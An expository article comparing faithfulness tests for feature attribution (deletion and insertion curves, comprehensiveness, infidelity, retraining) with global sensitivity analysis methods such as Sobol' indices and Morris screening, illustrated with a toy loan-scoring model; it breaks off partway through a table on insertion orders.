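# What global sensitivity analysis teaches about faithfulness metrics for feature attribution

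## What do faithfulness tests and sensitivity analysis each measure?

Feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a score for its part in that prediction. Different methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. To choose between explanations, researchers run faithfulness tests, in which they change some of the features, run the model again, and check whether the output changes as the scores imply. Sensitivity analysis, which developed around simulation models in fields such as chemistry, hydrology and nuclear safety, also consists of changing inputs and observing outputs, and its practitioners have spent decades working out how this procedure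 can go wrong.

An explanation is faithful if it describes the model accurately, whether or not people find it convincing. The law sometimes requires faithfulness. In the United States, a lender that denies a loan must state its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026, *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*).

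### A loan model with four features

Suppose a lender's model, f, computes a credit score from four facts about an applicant:

score = 20 + (income × years in current job) / 10 + savings − 3 × missed payments

Income and savings are in thousands of dollars. We can check this model by hand, though real models are far less tidy. We want to explain the score of an applicant, x, who has the values in the table's second column and scores 76.

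| Feature | Applicant | Reference value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 60 | 40 | 8 |
| Savings | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Years in current job | 6 | 2 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 0 | 2 | 6 |

To "remove" a feature, testers replace its value with a reference value, often called a baseline, because the formula needs all four numbers to run. Here the reference values describe an average past applicant, who scores 32. Other common choices are zero, random noise, or a value from another data point.

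A mask records which features keep their own value (1) and which take the reference value (0). With the features in the same order as in the table, the mask (1, 0, 1, 1) replaces only savings and gives a score of 66. There are 2^4 = 16 possible masks for four features, and 2^d for d features.

The last column shows one possible attribution, the features' Shapley values. A Shapley value is a feature's contribution when it switches from the reference value to the applicant's own, averaged over all the orders in which the features could switch. The four values add up to 44, the difference between 76 and 32. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using the same calculation, with an approved applicant's profile as the reference, to choose the reasons given in denial notices.

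### The main families of test

**Deletion and insertion curves.** Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced these two tests for image classifiers. For deletion, the tester replaces features one after another, starting with the highest score, and plots the output; a steep fall, and so a small area under the curve, counts in the attribution's favour. Insertion starts from the reference input and restores features in the same order, and there a steep rise is good. The loan model gives 76, 52, 42, 38, 32 on the way down and 32, 48, 58, 70, 76 on the way up. (Income is worth 4 points in one direction and 12 in the other, because its effect depends on years in the job.)

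Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a measure that did not depend on human judgement. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road under it, an explanation that highlights the road is correct, even though a human annotator would mark it wrong. The insertion and deletion curves are both still widely used. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), the score for an attribution of an image is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) applies the method to sales forecasts, where masking inputs in order of attribution degraded the forecast much faster than masking them in random order.

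**Comprehensiveness and sufficiency.** DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) introduced both measures in *ERASER*, a benchmark of language tasks in which people have marked the supporting evidence. The tester picks a group of top-scoring features. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when that group is removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only that group is kept, so lower is better. For the top two features in the loan example, years in the job and savings, comprehensiveness is 76 − 42 = 34 and sufficiency is 76 − 58 = 18. Comprehensiveness uses one point on the deletion curve, and sufficiency uses one point on the insertion curve. DeYoung and colleagues offered the pair as a starting point and called how to measure faithfulness an open question. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies language models with some attention layers removed, still applies both measures to the top 10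 to 50 per cent of tokens.

**Correlation over random subsets.** The tester chooses which features to replace without using the attribution. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a test by Bhatt and colleagues in which the tester replaces subsets of a fixed size, one subset at a time, and correlates the drop in output with the sum of the subset's scores. Across the six pairs of features in the loan example, the correlation is 0.96. It is below 1 because every pair that contains income or years, but not both, causes a drop 4 points larger than the sum of its scores.

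**Infidelity.** This measure, due to Yeh and colleagues, is the mean squared error of the attribution as a forecast:

infidelity = E[(φ·I − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

In this formula, I is a random change to the input, φ is the attribution, and E is the average over the changes. The scores must now be slopes, so 20 points for four extra years in the job becomes 5 points per year. The tester must also choose the distribution of I. Sarpong and Commey note that Gaussian noise makes infidelity a test of robustness to noise, while changes to a few features at a time make it a test of removal. Infidelity in the loan example is 10.7 with the six pairs as the changes.

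**Removal with retraining.** Hooker and colleagues objected that a model may do badly on a masked input only because it saw nothing like it in training. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, their alternative, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), masks the top-scoring features throughout the data, trains a new model on what is left, and compares its accuracy with that of a model trained after random masking. If the attribution is faithful, masking the top-scoring features should reduce accuracy much more than random masking does. Retraining takes enough compute to deter many users, and *H-Sets* (2026), a study of feature interactions in image classifiers, did not use ROAR for that reason. Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new model's accuracy shows what a learner can extract from the remaining features, which may differ from what the original model did with all of them.

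These tests measure different quantities. Doubling every score in the loan table leaves both curves, comprehensiveness, sufficiency and the correlation unchanged, but raises infidelity from 10.7 to 416, because only infidelity depends on the scale of the scores. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They attribute this conflict to the explanations, which can be interpreted in more than one way. A list of scores can be read as a prediction of how the output will change, as a ranking, or as a selection of a few important features, and each reading requires a different test.

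### Sensitivity analysis

*An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard definition of sensitivity analysis as the study of how to allocate the uncertainty in a model's output to the different sources of uncertainty in its inputs. For the loan model, this would mean working out how much of the spread in applicants' credit scores comes from the spread in each feature, such as income or savings. *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* (Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues) defines the field more broadly, as the study of how the outputs of a system relate to its inputs.

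Tarantola and colleagues start their timeline in 1905, when the statistician Karl Pearson proposed a measure of association for variables with a non-linear relation. Ronald Fisher's work on the design of experiments followed in the 1920s and 1930s. Sensitivity analysis took shape as a field in the 1970s and 1980s, once researchers could use computers to experiment on models instead of on crops or chemicals. Chemists developed a method based on Fourier analysis in the 1970s, and in 1993 the Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published the variance decomposition that much current work builds on.

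By the end of the 1990s, a community had formed around *global* sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies all the inputs together over wide ranges. In the older, *local* kind, the analyst stays close to one nominal point and typically changes one input at a time, which hides any effect that appears only when several inputs change together. Tarantola and colleagues report that local analysis still dominates in practically every discipline.

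### Is model interpretation already sensitivity analysis?

Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, argue that interpreting a machine-learning model can be seen as a form of sensitivity analysis. Part of their case is historical. In 1948, the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published a way of splitting a function into simpler pieces. Sobol's indices are based on it, and machine-learning researchers later redeveloped the approach as the partial dependence plot, which shows how a model's average prediction varies with one feature. Likewise, "ablation analysis", which changes a learning algorithm's settings step by step, closely resembles the one-at-a-time methods of sensitivity analysis.

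If sensitivity analysis is defined loosely, Scholbeck and colleagues' thesis is close to true by definition, since every explanation of a model relates outputs to inputs. Their more useful proposal is to adopt the field's formal "settings", which state what importance means before anyone computes it. One setting is to find the most influential inputs, and another is to find inputs that can safely stay fixed. Scholbeck and colleagues complain that in machine learning the method often determines the concept of importance, and that nobody has defined a ground-truth feature importance. They may overrate sensitivity analysis a little, since Razavi and colleagues, who work in the field, call it "a paradigm defined largely by method rather than purpose".

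Scholbeck and colleagues cover methods that produce explanations but not ways of evaluating them, such as deletion curves, infidelity and retraining. Their chain of functions runs from data and hyperparameters through the trained model and ends at the explanation. Yet a faithfulness test fits their thesis at least as well as an attribution method does, because the tester also varies inputs and records outputs. Testing an attribution then amounts to checking one sensitivity analysis against another, and without a ground truth we can't assume that the test is more reliable than the attribution.

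### One applicant, many masks

A valid objection is that global sensitivity analysis describes a model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs, whereas an attribution concerns a single prediction. If the applicant's savings had been exactly average, replacing them with the reference value would change nothing, and savings would deserve an attribution of zero, even though the model's score moves point for point with savings across applicants in general. A population-wide index is therefore the wrong standard for judging an individual attribution.

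It leaves out a second space in which inputs can vary. In the first space, the population, the applicant changes and each feature ranges over all the values that people have. In the second, the applicant and the reference values stay fixed and only the mask varies, so each feature has just two possible values. If the sixteen masks of the loan example are equally likely, the score is a random variable with mean 52 and variance 154. Dividing that variance among the four features is a sensitivity analysis in the strict sense, with every input varying at once, but it applies only to this applicant.

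Attribution researchers already work in this second space. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed a method called RISE alongside their two curves. It covers an image with random masks and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the masks that leave that pixel visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes explicit that the procedure for generating masks defines a probability distribution over them, and that the scores are conditional averages under that distribution.

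Some tests do not fit either space. Infidelity with Gaussian noise explores a cloud of points around x instead of a set of masks. Drawing reference values from other applicants makes a test depend on the population again, and tests that retrain the model mask the entire dataset. None of the tests stays at a single point, and a "local" test can evaluate the model far from x. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion, arguing that deletion starts from the real image and tests the model close to it, while insertion starts from a black picture. Deletion stays close to the image only for the first few steps. A complete deletion curve ends with every feature replaced, which in the loan example means at the average applicant, 44 points away.

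Someone testing faithfulness faces the same decisions as someone planning a global sensitivity analysis: which combinations of inputs to try, how much weight to give each combination, what to substitute for the original values, and how to summarize the results in one number. Shanklin and colleagues reach a similar list by starting from eight published tests. They rewrite each test as a distribution over comparisons, a rule for assessing each comparison, and a rule for combining the assessments, and they find that the tests differ only in their choices for these three parts.

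The tests differ widely on the first decision alone. In the loan example, a deletion curve uses 5 of the 16 masks, comprehensiveness uses 2, and the correlation over pairs uses 7. Each count includes the untouched applicant. The fractions are tiny for images. A 224 by 224 pixel image has 2^50,176 masks, a number with more than 15,000 digits, and a deletion curve passes through at most 50,177 of them. When Petsiuk and colleagues designed RISE, they pointed out that a larger space of masks requires more samples, and they used coarse masks to shrink it. Their deletion test, however, follows a single path through the full space, and the attribution being tested determines that path.

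## How do variance-based and screening methods measure importance?

One-at-a-time analysis, in which each input returns to its starting value before the next one moves, explores the space of inputs as thinly as a deletion curve explores the masks. A function of three inputs is enough to show the danger:

f = X1 + 3 · X2 · X3

Each input is equally likely to take any value from −1 to 1, and the inputs are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others.

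### One input at a time

Suppose the analyst starts at the centre, where all three inputs are 0. Increasing X1 by 1 raises the output by 1. Changing X2 or X3 alone does nothing, because the other is 0 and their product stays at 0. The analyst would conclude that only X1 matters. Yet X2 and X3 together can push the output anywhere between −3 and 3, three times as far as X1 can. If the analyst had started with X2 and X3 at 0.5, each would have shown an effect of 1.5 per unit and ranked above X1.

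*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to argue against varying one input at a time, and *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) repeats the argument. In a cube with sides of length 1, an analyst who starts at the centre and moves one input by half its range reaches the middle of a face, never a corner. Every point the analyst can reach therefore lies within the sphere that just touches the faces. That sphere fills about half the cube in three dimensions but only 0.25 per cent in ten, and the analyst explores even less than the sphere because the steps only run along the axes.

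The comparison of volumes somewhat overstates the problem, because a global analysis also leaves most of a ten-dimensional cube empty. The cube has 1,024 corners, and no practical sample can fill it. One-at-a-time points are a problem because they all lie on a few lines through a single point, where joint effects may not show up. Whether this does any harm depends on the model. If the output is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, steps along the axes reveal everything. In the example, the product is 0 at every point on every axis, so more one-at-a-time steps from the centre would not reveal its effect.

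### Splitting a function into components

A global analysis has to work out which inputs, alone or jointly, account for the variation in the output. The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) does this by writing the function as a sum:

f = f0 + (one term for each input) + (one term for each pair) + … + (one term for all inputs together)

The analyst builds the terms from the bottom up, with E standing for an average over the input distribution:

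- f0 = E[f], the overall mean
- f_i = E[f | X_i] − f0, what knowing X_i alone adds to the mean
- f_ij = E[f | X_i, X_j] − f_i − f_j − f0, what knowing the pair adds to that

Larger groups follow the same pattern. Mase, Owen and Seiler, in *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022), put the rule in words: do not credit a group of inputs with anything that a smaller group inside it can explain, and average over all the inputs outside the group. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) gives the equivalent closed formula, an alternating sum of conditional averages. For a pair, it is

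f_ij = E[f | X_i, X_j] − E[f | X_i] − E[f | X_j] + E[f]

In the example, the mean output is 0. Knowing X1 makes the expected output X1, so f_1 = X1. Knowing only X2 leaves the expected output at 0, because X3 is as likely to be negative as positive, so f_2 = 0. By the same reasoning, f_3 = 0. Knowing both X2 and X3 gives f_23 = 3 · X2 · X3. All other terms are 0, so the function was already in its ANOVA form.

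Averaging any component over one of its own inputs gives 0. Of any two different components, at least one contains an input that the other lacks. Because the inputs are independent, we can average the product of the two components over that input first, which gives 0. The components are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up to the variance of f. Here X1 has variance 1/3 and 3 · X2 · X3 has variance 9 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1, so the total variance V is 4/3. This argument fails when the inputs are dependent, as features in real data usually are.

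The sixteen equally likely masks in the loan example meet the condition because each feature switches independently of the others. Years in the job contribute 100 of the total variance of 154, savings 25, income 16 and missed payments 9. The interaction between income and years in the job contributes the remaining 4.

### First-order, closed and total indices

Sobol' turned these variances into measures of importance by dividing them by V. The first-order index of an input is the share that belongs to its own component:

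S_i = Var(E[f | X_i]) / V

In the example, the first-order indices are 0.25, 0 and 0. Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis*, describe S_i as the fraction by which the output's variance would shrink, on average, if X_i were fixed. The average matters because the effect can depend on the value at which X_i is fixed. Fixing X2 at 0 cuts the variance from 1.33 to 0.33, while fixing it at 1 raises the variance to 3.33. Over all values of X2, the decreases and increases cancel exactly, so S_2 is 0.

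X2 and X3 thus score zero, as they did in the one-at-a-time analysis, even though the first-order index is computed over the whole cube. An analyst who varies all the inputs together can still miss interactions by summarizing the results with a measure that averages them away.

One way to bring the interactions back is to consider groups. The closed index of a group is the share of variance explained by knowing every input in it, which is the sum of all the components that lie inside the group. For X2 and X3 together it is 0.75, and for X1 and X2 it is only 0.25. Another way is to go from the opposite end and suppose that every input except X_i is known. The total index is the share of variance that still remains:

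T_i = E[Var(f | all inputs except X_i)] / V

Equivalently, T_i is 1 minus the closed index of all the other inputs, so it includes every variance component that involves X_i. In the example, X1 and X3 together explain 0.25 of the variance, so T_2 is 0.75. The three total indices are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75.

X1 therefore ranks first by S and last by T. Both rankings are correct, but they serve different purposes. X1 is the best input to measure precisely if the goal is to reduce uncertainty in the output. It is also the best of the three to hold constant if the goal is to simplify the model, because its low T means that fixing it has the least effect on the output. An input is safe to fix if its total index is 0, but it may be essential even if its first-order index is 0.

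A function of d inputs has 2^d − 1 components, or 1,023 for ten inputs, so analysts usually report only S and T for each input. If S_i equals T_i, input i does not interact with the others. Otherwise, the difference T_i − S_i is the share of variance due to its interactions. Lo Piano and colleagues point out that this difference does not show which other inputs are involved.

The total indices in the example add up to 1.75 because they count the interaction once for X2 and again for X3. The Shapley effect avoids this by averaging the explained variance an input adds over all the orders in which inputs can join, as in the loan example. X2 adds 0.75 if it joins after X3 and nothing if it joins before, so its Shapley effect is 0.375. The three effects are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375, which sum to 1. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, state that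 when inputs are independent, each component's variance is divided equally among the inputs involved. The Shapley effect of an input therefore always lies between S_i and T_i.

The same rule can explain a single prediction when it is applied to the components instead of their variances. At the point (0.5, 0.8, −0.6), where f = −0.94, the component for X1 is 0.5 and the joint component for X2 and X3 is −1.44. Splitting the joint component equally between X2 and X3 gives the three inputs scores of 0.5, −0.72 and −0.72. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* calls these the fANOVA Shapley values. They measure the prediction against an average over the input distribution, whereas the loan example used one fixed reference applicant.

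### Estimating the indices by sampling

For a real model nobody can do these integrals by hand. The standard sampling scheme needs only the ability to run the model:

1. Draw N random points and write them as the rows of a matrix A, with one column for each input. Draw N more and write them as a matrix B.
2. For each input i, copy A and replace column i with column i of B. This gives one hybrid matrix for each input.
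3. Run the model on every row of A, of B and of the hybrid matrices.
4. To get T_i, compare A with the hybrid matrix for input i. Paired rows differ only in that input.
5. To get S_i, compare B with the same hybrid matrix. Paired rows now have only input i in common, so the covariance of their outputs estimates the variance due to X_i alone.

For step 4, most analysts use a formula named after Jansen:

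T_i ≈ [(1 / 2N) × sum over rows of (f(row of A) − f(hybrid row))²] / V

It works because half the average squared difference between two independent draws of a quantity equals its variance. Redrawing X_i while all the other inputs stay put therefore gives the variance that remains when the others are known, and averaging over the rows gives the numerator of T_i. (Lo Piano and colleagues trace the formula to a 1982 publication in Russian by Šaltenis and Dzemyda, seventeen years before Jansen's.)

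Suppose one row of A is (0.5, 0.8, −0.6) and the matching row of B is (−0.2, −0.4, 0.9). Replacing only X1 with its value from B changes the output from −0.94 to −1.64. Replacing only X2 changes it to 1.22, and replacing only X3 changes it to 2.66. Half the squared differences are 0.245, 2.33 and 6.48. Over many rows, their averages approach 1/3, 1 and 1, and dividing these by the output variance, 4/3, gives the total indices.

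For k inputs, the total indices alone require N(k + 1) runs, and both sets require N(k + 2). With N = 1,000, the example needs 5,000 runs, and T_2 would have a standard error of about 0.04. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, warn that in practice an analyst may need 10,000 runs to estimate one input's index to within 10 per cent. They add that quasi-random sequences, which spread the points more evenly than random sampling does, sometimes reduce the number of runs needed tenfold. For a classifier of 224 by 224 pixel images, treating each pixel as an input, N = 1,000 would mean 50 million runs.

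The choice of formula for T can change how inputs are ranked. In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020) tested eight formulas on thousands of randomly generated cases with 3 to 100 inputs. The median correlation between the estimated and true rankings was about 0.9 for the best four formulas, including Jansen's, about 0.35 for most of the others, and 0.2 for the worst. Some of the weaker formulas also produced impossible indices, below 0 or above 1. Puy and colleagues computed the "true" indices with Jansen's formula on a larger sample, which may favour it slightly but can hardly explain so large a gap. The R package *sensobol* (2021) uses Jansen's formula for T by default.

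Puy and colleagues also ran a sensitivity analysis of their own benchmark, varying the number of runs, the test function, the input distribution and the accuracy measure all at once. When the aim was to rank inputs, the choice of accuracy measure alone explained 20 to 30 per cent of the variance in an estimator's score, and interactions among the choices explained roughly 30 to 55 per cent. They concluded that researchers should stop benchmarking estimators by changing one setting at a time.

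### Morris screening

Analysts with slow models often begin with screening, which uses few model runs to separate inputs that may matter from those that do not. The statistician Max Morris proposed the best-known screening method in *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991). His method still changes one input at a time, but from randomly chosen starting points.

The analyst divides the range of each input into a few levels and picks a random point on the resulting grid. From there the analyst moves one input by a set step and divides the change in output by the step, which gives an elementary effect. The next input moves from the new point, without any return to the start, and so on until every input has moved once. With levels at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and steps of size 1, one such trajectory through the example might look like this:

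| Point (X1, X2, X3) | Output | Input just moved | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1, 0.5) | −2.5 | none | none |
| (−1, 0, 0.5) | −1 | X2 | 1.5 |
| (−1, 0, −0.5) | −1 | X3 | 0 |
| (0, 0, −0.5) | 0 | X1 | 1 |

If X3 had moved first, while X2 was still at −1, its elementary effect would have been −3 instead of 0. A single trajectory is therefore no more reliable than an ordinary one-at-a-time analysis, and the method relies on repetition. *The Uranie platform* (2018), which describes a software package for uncertainty analysis, gives 5 to 10 as the usual number of trajectories. Using r trajectories requires r(d + 1) runs, so ten trajectories require 40 runs in the example.

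The analyst summarizes the elementary effects of each input in two numbers, the mean of their absolute values and the standard deviation of their signed values. In the example, whatever the step size, the elementary effect is 1 for X1, 3 · X3 for X2 and 3 · X2 for X3. If the starting points can fall anywhere in the cube, the mean absolute effects are 1, 1.5 and 1.5. A coarse grid can distort these means, and with four evenly spaced levels they are 1, 2 and 2. Morris originally used the signed mean, which is 0 for both X2 and X3 because their positive and negative effects cancel. Using absolute values prevents this. *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) credits later researchers with the change and notes that the standard deviation must still be calculated from the signed values.

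The standard deviations are 0 for X1 and about 1.73 for the other two inputs. A standard deviation of 0 means that the input has the same effect everywhere, and a large one means that the effect varies from place to place. The effect may vary with the input's own value, because the output is a curved function of it, or with the value of another input, which is an interaction. The standard deviation cannot distinguish between these two causes. For example, replacing 3 · X2 · X3 with 1.5 · X2², which involves no interaction, changes the elementary effect of X2 for small steps from 3 · X3 to 3 · X2. These have the same distribution, so the mean absolute effect is still 1.5 and the standard deviation is still about 1.73.

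Morris knew this, according to *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis* (2019). *Design of Experiments for Screening* (Woods and Lewis, 2015) explains that an elementary effect that changes with X_i itself indicates curvature, and one that changes with some other X_j indicates an interaction. The standard deviation measures how much the effects vary but not which input they vary with. The variance-based indices do distinguish curvature from interaction. For 1.5 · X2² the first-order and total indices of X2 are equal, whereas for 3 · X2 · X3 they are 0 and 0.75.

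Iooss and Lemaître applied screening to a simplified model of river flooding with eight inputs. Using five trajectories (45 runs), they were able to set aside three inputs: the length and width of the river stretch and its upstream level. For a second output, the cost of the dyke and of any flood, screening showed that dyke height had a strong effect, with curvature or interactions. In a linear regression on the same output, dyke height's share of the variance was 0.00. A regression coefficient summarizes an input by its average linear trend, so it can miss an influential input, much as the first-order index misses X2.

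Morris screening can also miss important inputs. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) point out in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* that steps comparable in size to the whole range will miss any behaviour on a finer scale. If the example had a fourth input that entered as sin(2π · X4), the term would be 0 at all five levels of the grid above, and X4 would appear to have no effect. With few trajectories, the method may also sample an input only where its effect is small. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an adaptive variant in which the analyst does extra runs for the inputs that seem unimportant, because wrongly discarding one of them is the more serious error.

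Screening is similar to estimating the total index, because each term in Jansen's sum comes from stepping one input from a random point. *From screening to quantitative sensitivity analysis. A unified approach* (2011) builds on this similarity with a "radial" design, in which the analyst steps each input in turn from the same random point, then repeats the process from another random point. An ordinary one-at-a-time analysis is a radial design with one starting point. An analyst can therefore screen with a handful of points, then add more until the sample is large enough to estimate total indices.

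### Slopes in place of steps

If the function is differentiable, an analyst can use its slopes instead of finite steps. The most useful derivative-based measure is the squared slope averaged over the whole input distribution, E[(∂f/∂X_i)²]. In the example, it is 1 for X1 and 3 for both X2 and X3, since the slope with respect to X2 is 3 · X3.

Unlike the Morris statistics, this measure has a proven link to the total index. Collect all the ANOVA components that contain X_i. Their sum has variance V · T_i, it averages to 0 over X_i, and its slope in X_i is the same as that of f, because the rest of the function does not contain X_i. A classical result, the Poincaré inequality, limits how large such a function can be on average if its slopes are small. For an input that is uniform between a and b, the result is

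T_i ≤ [(b − a)² / π²] × E[(∂f/∂X_i)²] / V

The upper bounds in the example are 0.30, 0.91 and 0.91, and the true total indices are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75. Each bound is about 22 per cent too high, as it is for any function that is linear in the corresponding input.

An input with a small bound is safe to fix, but a large bound does not establish that an input is important. Kucherenko and Iooss caution that for highly non-linear models a ranking by slopes can differ greatly from a ranking by T. If the example had a fourth input that added a small, rapid oscillation, 0.1 · sin(50 · X4), that input's average squared slope would be about 12, four times that of X2, yet it would contribute only 0.4 per cent of the variance. The upper bound on its total index would be 3.8, which is uninformative because the index cannot exceed 1.

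Kucherenko and Iooss note that reverse-mode differentiation calculates the slopes for all inputs together, using at most four to six times the computation of running the function once. Developers train neural networks with this technique, which they call backpropagation. For the image classifier, calculating slopes at 1,000 points would take the equivalent of at most 6,000 runs, compared with 50 million for the Sobol' indices. This saving is available only where the features vary continuously, because slopes have no meaning for masks that can only be on or off.

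### Do the methods agree?

| Measure | X1 | X2 | X3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time effect from the centre | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First-order index | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Total index | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Shapley effect | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Morris mean absolute effect | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Morris standard deviation | 0 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Derivative-based upper bound on the total index | 0.30 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

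The example exaggerates the conflict because its interacting inputs have no first-order effects. In *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*, Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) applied a range of global methods to three simulators of differing complexity and found that the rankings mostly agreed. They considered the choice of input ranges particularly critical, whichever method the analyst uses.

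How important an input is, and how much of that importance counts as interaction, depends on both the function and the input distribution. In the example, suppose the formula for f stays the same but the range of X3 is halved, so that it runs from −0.5 to 0.5. The variance of the product falls from 1 to 0.25, the total indices of X1, X2 and X3 become 0.57, 0.43 and 0.43, and X1 moves from last place to first. X2 becomes less important even though its own range hasn't changed. If X3 instead keeps its original width but is shifted to run from 0 to 2, the first-order index of X2 rises from 0 to 0.69. Knowing X2 is now informative by itself because X3 is never negative.

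### A diagnosis without a cure

Sensitivity analysts identified the one-at-a-time error long ago but have not stopped it. Saltelli and Annoni hoped in 2010 that their geometric proof would be a "possibly definitive" argument. Saltelli and colleagues then collected the twenty most cited papers on sensitivity analysis of models published between 2012 and 2017 in each of 19 subject areas. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, they kept 280 and found that 42 per cent of these failed to explore the input space properly.

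Of the 280 papers, 34 per cent changed one input at a time, 41 per cent used a global method, and 25 per cent had an unclear method or no sensitivity analysis. The 42 per cent figure seems to leave out that last group. A one-at-a-time analysis is harmless if the model is linear, but Saltelli and colleagues could confirm linearity for only 7 per cent of the papers, while 61 per cent clearly used non-linear models. Even if every doubtful model were linear, more than 20 per cent of the papers would still have used an inadequate method. Several of the reviewers helped develop the global methods they recommend, so they were not neutral, but deciding whether a paper changed its inputs singly or together takes little judgement. They counted Morris screening as global because it takes its steps from many points in the input space.

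Saltelli and colleagues give partly speculative explanations for why the error persists. Many modellers have little training in statistics and copy methods from highly cited papers, which the review found to be an unreliable guide. One-at-a-time results are also easy to interpret, because any change in the output must be due to the one input that moved. Moving many inputs at once makes a model more likely to crash, which Saltelli and colleagues regard as an advantage because crashes expose bugs. A global analysis done honestly can also show that the output is too uncertain to support the conclusion the modeller wanted. Of the 35 papers in the review on the methodology itself, 24 advocated global methods.

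## What does a deletion or insertion curve measure when features interact?

Like a Morris trajectory, a deletion or insertion curve changes one feature at a time and keeps earlier changes in place. Later steps can therefore reveal interactions that changing each feature alone from the starting input would miss. The attribution being tested sets the order of the changes, and an interaction's contribution to the area under the curve depends on where the interacting features fall in that order.

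### From flipped pixels to areas

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the deletion curve in roughly its present form to compare heatmaps (attributions drawn over an image). An earlier test had flipped single binary pixels, but Samek and colleagues ranked squares of 9 by 9 pixels by relevance and overwrote them with random values, most relevant first. Their score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), was the average drop in the classifier's output over the steps. They stopped after 100 squares, or 15.7 per cent of the image, because they cared mainly about the top of the ranking.

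They tested three heatmap methods on 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which they had helped to develop, did best. The method they called "sensitivity analysis" did worst, and on one collection it did worse than a random order. That method uses the slope of the output at the image itself, so the result counts only against local sensitivity analysis.

Petsiuk and colleagues, who added the insertion curve three years later, reasoned that removing the cause of a decision should change the decision. This argument is good if the cause is a single feature. But if a decision needs two features together, removing either one changes it, and then removing the other has no further effect.

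### Splitting the area into effects

Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, worked out how the area depends on interactions. They consider any two inputs, which may both be real data points, and a path that switches features from the values of one to the values of the other. Call the starting input r, for reference, and the end point x. Write f(S) for the output when the features in the set S have their values from x and all others have their values from r. If the features switch in the order 1, 2, …, n, the insertion curve passes through n + 1 outputs, and the area is their sum:

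area = f(none) + f(1) + f(1, 2) + … + f(1, 2, …, n)

(Other definitions of the area divide by n or treat the end points differently, which has no effect on which order scores highest.)

The next step is to split each output into effects of single features and of groups. The functional ANOVA does this by averaging over a distribution. Hama and colleagues use the less familiar anchored decomposition, which takes differences from the fixed point r:

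- Δ_i = f(i) − f(none), the effect of switching feature i alone
- Δ_ij = f(i, j) − f(i) − f(j) + f(none), what switching both adds beyond the two separate effects

For a larger group u, the difference Δ_u is a signed sum of f(v) over all subsets v of u. Each term has a plus sign if the sizes of u and v differ by an even number, and a minus sign if they differ by an odd number. For the empty group, the difference is f(none). The differences for all subsets of S add up to f(S).

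In the loan model, with the average applicant as r, switching income alone raises the score from 32 to 36, and switching years in the job alone raises it to 48. Switching both raises it to 60. The single effects are 4 and 16, and the interaction is 60 − 36 − 48 + 32 = 8.

The theorem follows by counting. A group's difference is absent from the curve until the last of its members has switched, and after that it is part of every remaining output. If the last member is in position p, there are n − p + 1 such outputs. Therefore

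area = sum over groups u of (n − position of the last member of u + 1) × Δ_u

where the empty group has position 0. The Shapley values in the loan example put the features in the order years, savings, income, missed payments:

| Group | Difference | Position of last member | Outputs that include it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference score) | 32 | 0 | 5 | 160 |
| Years | 16 | 1 | 4 | 64 |
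| Savings | 10 | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Income | 4 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Missed payments | 6 | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| Years and income | 8 | 3 | 2 | 16 |

The contributions add up to 284, the same as the sum along the curve (32 + 48 + 58 + 70 + 76). Years comes first, but its interaction with income contributes nothing until income is added third. A high area therefore requires adding features with large single effects early, all members of a positive interaction early, and at least one member of a negative interaction late.

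### The Shapley order can lose

A Shapley value divides each anchored difference equally among the members of its group, regardless of order, while the area assigns the whole difference to the step at which the last member switches. Hama and colleagues use a small example to show that the two can give different results. Three features have single effects of 3, 2 and 1, and the first two have an interaction of −1.5, perhaps because they carry some of the same information. There are no other interactions, and the reference output is set to 0. The Shapley values are 3 − 0.75 = 2.25, 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and 1.

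| Order | Outputs along the curve | Area |
|---|---|---|
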